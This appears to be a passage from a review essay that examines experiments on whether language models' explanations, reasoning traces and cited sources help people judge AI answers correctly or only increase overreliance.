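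Researchers also often fix the model's accuracy by choosing the cases. Mishra and colleagues included three right pieces of advice for every wrong one, both when the assessments from photographs and specifications agreed and when they conflicted, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. When people could see the assessments, they still followed the advice more often if the two agreed, which shows that they treated agreement as evidence. But in real use, conflict might well signal a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use that signal.

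If the model's accuracy is fixed at 50% in a yes-or-no task, explanations that are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers can't raise reviewers' scores. But reviewers also see far more mistakes than they would with a good model, which may make them unusually suspicious. By contrast, an officer whose model is wrong on two of every 100 applications could go for weeks without seeing a mistake.

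### Confidence

A reviewer's confidence matters because it affects which cases she checks again or passes to a colleague. Her confidence is calibrated if it matches how often she is right, so about 90% of the decisions she is 90% sure about should be correct.

Calibration alone isn't enough. An officer who accepted every answer and always said she was 80% sure would be perfectly calibrated with this model, but she would have no idea which 20 answers were wrong. Kornowicz used a measure that also rewards telling cases apart, the Brier score. It is the average of

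(*q* − *o*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. Kornowicz paid participants nothing extra for a score of 0.25 or worse and £6 for a perfect score of 0, which gave them a reason to state what they really believed.

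### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they liked or trusted an explanation is easier than any of these methods, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also included such ratings. But people may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative, or trust one that is often wrong.

Favourable ratings can also go with both better and worse decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also overrelied on it more (0.22). Both correlations are modest, but one would expect them if these people accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

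*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-rated explanations help readers. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity consumption, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned each forecast, along with a list of how much each input had contributed to it, into a short explanation. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored more than 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then completed five tasks as the readers, so the results may not hold for people.

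In one task, the readers estimated each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They chose correctly 45.0% of the time without an explanation and 47.9% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5, which was statistically significant. With an explanation written for a different week, it rose to 3.90, which was borderline significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because explanations didn't raise confidence significantly in another comparison on the same forecasts. Explanations didn't clearly improve accuracy in three other tasks either, although the results were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

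In the fifth task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input for half of the forecasts, for example by making past consumption in winter far too low. The readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the corrupted cases without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as though nothing was wrong. With explanations, their accuracy on the sound forecasts rose slightly, from 95.0% to 98.3%.

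With equal numbers of sound and corrupted forecasts, the explanations lowered readers' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%. Corrupted forecasts would probably be much rarer in practice. If they made up 5% of the total and readers behaved the same way, the explanations would raise overall accuracy from about 92% to 94%, even though readers would miss 85% of the corrupted forecasts instead of 70%.

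## Do explanations help lay readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people judge reviews or answer law school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations highlighted influential words or argued for an answer in prose. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. As Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people often make no better decisions with explanations based on features or rules than with the AI's answer alone.

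Five later experiments tested language models' written explanations on people with no special expertise.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. An AI called Theta answered four of the eight correctly.

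Theta was fictional, and its explanations came from ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, sometimes giving it the right answer and sometimes the wrong one, so the participants read post-hoc rationales. The researchers then removed the explanation from some responses and added three links from the search engine Perplexity to others. Each participant saw one response of every kind, couldn't search the web, and never learned which answers were right.

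| Response | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

The last column follows from the other two because half of the answers were right. In the first row, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The choice of questions probably explains this, since the wrong answer sounds more plausible on a question that most people get wrong.

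The explanations mainly made participants more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5, which looks like a modest improvement in judgement. With sources, it raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7. Averaged over both comparisons, the increases are about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones.

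Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one about 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the figure was 28% for both.

Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points on average and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. Yet participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the answer was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right one 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%, while those who ignored the links reached the right one 24% of the time. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of this difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so fabricated or irrelevant ones might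 well do worse.

Sources alone led to the most correct decisions in this experiment, but that result depends on how often the model is right. If participants kept the same acceptance rates, adding an explanation to the sources would improve their overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, although they would still accept more of its wrong answers.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two thirds of the continent's people live there, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share roughly half. Spotting these contradictions took simple arithmetic at most, yet participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Without any explanation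 they accepted about 73%, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and with only three of them, the difference may partly reflect which questions had contradictory explanations.

The participants couldn't talk to Theta, but 16 people in a smaller study by Kim and colleagues talked to ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When its first answer was wrong, they agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases. They then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong, but their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. When people answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, it was most often by checking sources, which happened in 7 of 11 such cases.

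### Length, doubt and persuasive language

A model can explain the same answer briefly or at length, and sound sure or unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects readers. Their 301 participants each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, or from a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. Between 50% and 63% of them were correct.

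The researchers also calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies. Users don't normally see these probabilities, which are imperfect but help identify wrong answers.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. On the exam questions, they mostly overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' confidence.

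Everyone in that experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations caused the overestimation. The second experiment, with 179 other people, comes closer to testing this. It used explanations of three lengths and three levels of confidence. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The short explanations had median lengths of 24 to 34 words, and the long ones 64 to 115.

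Participants trusted the short explanations more than the bare sentence, and the long ones most, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.57 with the bare sentence and 0.54 with the long explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers varied the expressed confidence regardless of the model's actual confidence.

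Expressed doubt strongly affected ratings, which were lowest when the text said "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure" and highest with "sure". This could be useful if the wording matched the model's own confidence. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when a participant had read "not sure" about an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. These ratings were closer to the true accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the default explanations did.

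This was a simulation, so nobody in the experiment saw 40 explanations whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more. Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered velocity, but the short explanation written to express doubt said that the carts "may have different velocities before and after the collision", which is true but irrelevant.

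Better ratings also didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after rating the model's, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all versions, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A programme officer who learned that a rejection was doubtful could at least pass it to a colleague, but the participants couldn't refer a question to anyone else.

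Marusich and colleagues compared explanations written to be persuasive to different degrees. Their 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language. Each participant made 20 decisions and, unlike those in the study by Kim and colleagues, found out after each one whether it was right.

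Explanations affected how often people followed GPT-4o but didn't significantly affect how often people were right. Only the neutral explanation significantly raised reliance compared with the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive version came close, and reliance appeared to fall back with the extreme version, perhaps because the language put people off. Explanations didn't noticeably change participants' calibration either.

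Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the explanations were harmless. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. By the formula in the previous section, an explanation that raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions by 5 points each would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

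Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. About 30% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive versions, though these differences weren't statistically significant. People also took longest to decide when they saw the extreme version, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared.

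### Traces, summaries and dual explanations

The explanations in these three studies argued for the model's answer, except those written to express doubt. Palod and colleagues compared such post-hoc rationales with three other formats, using the engineering entrance problems described earlier. Each group of 25 saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers, while each of the others also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc rationale or a dual explanation. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

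The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For traces this is 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9, or 55.3%. The table gives the results for all five groups.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
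|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53.4 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6 | 52.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 75.0 | 58.5 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 55.3 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

Another table in the paper lists the wrong answers accepted directly, and its figures differ from these by no more than 1.3 points.

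Palod and colleagues' results don't support the claims in their abstract that traces and post-hoc rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the dual explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, while post-hoc rationales raised them by 14 and 5 points. Text that was merely persuasive would have raised acceptance of both by similar amounts.

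Palod and colleagues also state that traces and post-hoc rationales increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to that group knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That may be true, but the comparison still matters, because if people can't judge a bare answer and do somewhat better with a trace, the trace has helped them.

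Readers made the same share of correct judgements with traces as with dual explanations. Their *d*′ score, which measures how well someone tells right from wrong regardless of how readily they accept answers, was about 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with dual explanations and 0.19 with answers alone. Traces made readers more willing to accept answers, while dual explanations did not change their willingness. Dual explanations would therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

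All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 200 judgements, and the main results come without significance tests. The largest gain in correct judgements, 6.6 points, is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The main evidence for dual explanations, a 6.5-point drop in wrong answers accepted, could also easily be due to chance.

The participants' ratings of whether the text helped them understand the AI add something here. The paper gives enough percentages to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers when they had found the text helpful:

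| Text that participants found helpful | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 89 | 84 |
| Summary of the trace | 83 | 71 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 79 | 60 |
| Dual explanation | 73 | 45 |

People accepted nearly all answers, right or wrong, when they felt that the trace had helped them, but only 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones when they felt that it hadn't. Most of the benefit of traces thus came from those that readers found unhelpful. A confusing trace may be a sign that the model struggled, and 56% of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of those with traces rated helpful. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had rejected its answer.

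Dual explanations look better in this comparison than in the overall figures. Readers who found one helpful could still reject more than half of the wrong answers. In this small sample, the format seems to have let readers feel they understood an answer without necessarily accepting it.

The effect of dual explanations also varied with participants' familiarity with the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it given more time, 64% of judgements were correct with a dual explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with a dual explanation and 80% with the answer alone. A list of possible objections might make someone doubt a sound judgement. These subgroups are even smaller, so the figures are at most a reason to test that idea.

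In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested traces and summaries on far more people. The 559 participants each solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the American law school entrance test, with an AI chat beside each problem. They had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask as many questions as they liked. One group received only GPT-5's answers, and another also received a summary of its reasoning. A third read the full trace from gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, and then had to press a button to see its answer. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten.

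| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The group with full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. All three groups overestimated their scores. The group with full traces did so most, because its members scored lower but estimated their scores at about the same level as the others did.

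The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust and made the chat more appealing, but they didn't change the number of problems solved. The result for full traces is harder to interpret, partly because a different model wrote them. That model scored the same on the ten problems, but it may have made different mistakes or handled follow-up questions less well. Participants in this group could also skip the button that revealed the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged independent thought and so, if anything, favoured this group. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment with the same model and layout for every group.

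Participants' descriptions of what they did suggest how a trace might do harm. About 35% of those with full traces mainly took the AI's answer, compared with 28% of those with summaries. Fewer of those with full traces worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's (21%, compared with 29% of those with summaries). About one in ten of those with full traces found the traces a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten them.

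Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. In every group, a randomly chosen correct response had only a 56% to 59% chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and the differences between groups were negligible. Participants who said they planned carefully and monitored their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. An organisation therefore can't identify its reliable reviewers just by asking staff how carefully they check.

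### Agreement and conflict

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison of how much each text changed the share of correct decisions. The figures are percentage-point changes relative to the same answers without that text.

| Experiment | Text added | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Post-hoc rationale, no sources | +3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Post-hoc rationale, with sources | −1 |
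| Palod and colleagues | Post-hoc rationale | +5 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | +2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | +7 |
| Palod and colleagues | Dual explanation | +7 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Summary of the trace | −1 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Reasoning trace | −7 |

Only the last change is clearly too large to be chance, but in that comparison the model and the layout changed along with the text. Marusich and colleagues also found no significant change in accuracy, and Steyvers and colleagues found that adding reasons didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. So none of the five provides solid evidence that a model's ordinary explanation makes lay readers better at judging its answers.

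The studies agree more clearly about how explanations affect people's attitudes. Explanations made people more confident in their decisions in one experiment, more confident in the model's answers in another, more inclined to follow the model in a third, and more trusting of it in a fourth. Palod and colleagues' participants also accepted more answers when shown a trace or a post-hoc rationale, but hardly more when shown a summary.

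The sharpest conflict is over reasoning traces, which appeared to help in one experiment and did harm in the other. The apparent benefit could be due to chance. The results may also differ because of how well participants could do without the trace. Those who saw only GPT-5's answers solved 6.18 problems, while the model alone solved 5, so they evidently contributed some good reasoning of their own, which a long trace could displace. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants mostly couldn't solve. Those who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, so a trace could do less harm.

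Results also conflict on whether explanations affect acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, acceptance of wrong answers rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than acceptance of right ones. Kim and colleagues found one pattern without sources and the other with them, which suggests that chance could produce differences of this size in experiments with a few hundred people.

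In four of the five experiments, the model was right only about half the time or slightly more, so persuasion alone could do little to raise accuracy. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, adding an explanation to the bare answer would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. It would also have raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 78% to 83%. Accepting every answer would have given them 90% accuracy. People might well behave differently with a more reliable model. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-5, from 2025.

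## Why do explanations help on some tasks and not on others?

The experiments with lay readers gave no solid evidence that ordinary explanations improve people's judgement, but researchers have found clear gains on a few tasks. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if the reader can use it to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) adds that people must find the check worth the effort.

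### Checking the answer

Suppose an AI answers that there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick.

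Suppose the AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and previous arrests as the main factors. The list describes how the AI decided, which may help an engineer find faults in the AI. But a reader who confirms both facts in the file still won't know whether the prediction is right.

The format of an explanation matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the AI's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, which is enough to confirm the answer. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise but ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlight is not enough to check the answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider checkability more important than faithfulness,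 which is how accurately the explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning. A path drawn through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI found the exit some other way.

An explanation can also let the reader check only part of an answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the reader can tell that the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the task is to find the closest of three exits, a path to one of them doesn't help much. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the reader could then compare them.

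Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed checking in five cases, and in all five, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, and some of their decisions are debatable.

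Guo and colleagues object in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can help people use information they already have, even if it doesn't reveal the right answer. They cite the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where highlighting words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, although no highlight can prove a review fake. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so the choice of words may have mattered little. Guo and colleagues also count any improvement over having no explanation, while Fok and Weld ask whether people and the AI together do better than either does alone.

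### Whether checking is worth the effort

A checkable explanation doesn't help readers who don't check it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, simple arithmetic would have exposed some of the wrong answers, yet participants accepted about 70% of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this kind of behaviour as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking, or of doing the task themselves, against accepting the answer, which takes no effort.

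They give no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *r* the probability that a check would then lead to the right one, *L* the value of avoiding the mistake and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays if

*qrL* > *c*.

Suppose the programme officer would give an hour of her time to avoid a wrong decision, and that her checks always work. If the model is wrong on 20% of applications, she should spend up to 12 minutes checking each one. If it is wrong on 2%, the limit falls to just over a minute. A good explanation can make checking more worthwhile by reducing the time it takes (*c*) or making it more likely to catch an error (*r*), but checking becomes less worthwhile as the model gets more accurate.

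Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study compared mazes of three sizes. The table shows how much the drawn path reduced overreliance. The values are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

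| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly helped on the largest mazes, where it also raised accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference on the smallest ones, as their account predicts for tasks people can easily do themselves. That is plausible, but the interval for the smallest mazes is so wide that it includes the effect found on the largest. The study is therefore good evidence that the path helped on hard mazes, but weaker evidence that it helped more on them than on easy ones.

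In the second study, some participants received the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn path, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. This is discouraging for explanations from language models, which are usually prose. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself.

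The third study made mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. A system that could mark its own mistakes could presumably also avoid them, so the result mainly confirms that people reject answers they know to be wrong.

The other two studies looked at incentives. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. People were also willing to give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the drawn path than for the written directions, or nearly 2 cents per maze. These stakes are small, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that people may behave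 differently when a mistake does real harm.

Two experiments with language models fit the account. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen et al., 2025), 125 people looked for errors in a model's mathematical reasoning. Participants found 73.5% of the errors in an ordinary reasoning trace and 85.6% when they could explore the same kind of reasoning as an interactive graph. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that both retrieved passages and written explanations made checking an AI's answers more efficient. But with the explanations, people relied more on answers the AI had synthesised and missed errors, perhaps because those answers were hard to check and easy to accept.

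### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on two very different tasks and paid them for each correct answer. One task was a set of visual puzzles, in which students chose from eight options the missing panel that completed the pattern in a grid of shapes. The other was a set of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

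In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer. The students could change their answer at each step.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
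| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues then compared the forms of help in a larger experiment with 100 students. Twenty worked alone, and the other 80 saw the AI's answer, in some cases with extra material. For each group with AI help, the researchers chose ten puzzles, exactly six of which the AI had answered correctly. Students working alone solved 24.6%, and the groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a text, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option made no significant difference compared with the answer alone.

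The texts may even have made the AI's mistakes harder to notice. Students who read them corrected 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, compared with 30 of 80 for students who saw probabilities. The differences in correction rates between the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

On the LSAT questions, the text made a large difference. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

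| What students saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Correct answers overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The last column follows from the other two because the AI was right on 60% of the questions. For ChatGPT's explanations,

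0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%.

This score is well above the 60% students would have got by accepting every answer. Of the 24-point gain over showing the answer alone, 16 points came from students accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. An explanation that merely persuaded people would have produced the first gain but probably not the second.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one, which agrees with the maze studies. A reader has to match a text about shapes to the panels phrase by phrase, much as they would match written directions to a maze, whereas a text about an argument can state the logical step directly.

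The prompts suggest that explanations may also help more when they cover every answer choice. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked the model to explain the best choice. For the LSAT, they asked for one or two sentences on every choice. Even when ChatGPT chose the wrong answer, its comment on the right one may have been sound, and a student could compare the comments. The two tasks also used different models, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. A cleaner test would use the same questions and model, and vary only whether the explanation covers one choice or all of them.

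The LSAT result is a problem for Fok and Weld's account, because their table lists explanations for LSAT questions among those that don't allow checking. They could reply that these new explanations do allow checking, but they would need evidence other than the fact that the explanations helped. Otherwise, no result could count against their account.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the type of task fully explains when explanations help. Fernandes and colleagues used similar questions and found that summaries of GPT-5's reasoning helped participants no more than its answers did. However, participants could ask GPT-5 questions, so the comparison group may have received explanations too.

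The gain is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 20 students per group. It is much less certain how far the result applies elsewhere. The error recovery figure depends on just four questions, and another four mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, evidently by mistake, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is that the groups differ in recovery. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether students with ChatGPT's help did better than they would have alone.

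The result also depends on the choice of questions, which fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. If students behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score 0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or 85%, which is worse than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. At these rates, reviewing the answers improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 81% of the time. Even in the best group, students failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers.

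### Forecasts and value judgements

A forecast has a right answer, but nobody can look it up yet. If the foundation's model rejects the literacy charity because "it will struggle to recruit tutors", the officer can check whether the charity has had trouble recruiting before, but not whether it will this time. In the formula above, *r* is close to zero, so careful checking has little value and she may as well decide how far to trust the model in general.

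Both accounts therefore predict that explaining a forecast will change how often people follow it without making them much better at spotting wrong forecasts. Marusich and colleagues' results on students' grades and people's incomes fit this prediction, although their experiment could have missed a small gain. Guo and colleagues allow that explanations could help more, because a reader may overlook or misjudge facts that make one outcome more likely. They add that information with no bearing on the particular case, such as the model's past accuracy, can be more useful than an explanation if it helps people decide when to trust their own knowledge.

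Chance also makes overreliance harder to interpret. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they follow whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what anyone could know at the time.

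There may be no right answer to a question of value, such as whether the foundation should tutor 40 children or repair a sports hall that 400 people use. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how groups decide. When a puzzle has a demonstrable solution, a group needs only one member to find it, because the others can recognise that it is right. A group succeeds on questions of value by reaching agreement.

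Neither account predicts whether explanations improve value judgements, since both define success by correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues list such tasks among those they haven't tested. An explanation could still be useful if it states the priority behind the recommendation. An officer who reads that the model favoured the sports hall because it serves more people can check whether the foundation's policy ranks projects that way, though the policy itself may be open to dispute.

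### Text that only looks checkable

Numbered steps and precise figures make an explanation look easy to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help readers judge answers. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

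The readers were three language models, so the results may not fully apply to people. Rewriting explanations as numbered steps lowered the score on school word problems by 0.017 to 0.047 for all three models that had written the explanations, and had mixed effects on other questions. Simplifying the language lowered the word-problem score further. The rewritten explanations contained no new information that could expose an error.

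Training can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model called Tulu before and after a training stage that adjusted it towards responses that people or other models prefer. Without an explanation, readers had accepted some of its wrong answers to word problems. Its explanations exposed about 72% of these before the training stage and about 60% afterwards. More accurate models also tended to score lower, mostly because readers missed their mistakes. This may be partly because strong models make their mistakes on harder questions.

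People may not benefit from an explanation even when they can follow every step. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of four judgements out of 152. They had passed a mathematics test to take part and could evidently check most answers themselves, so the explanations added little.

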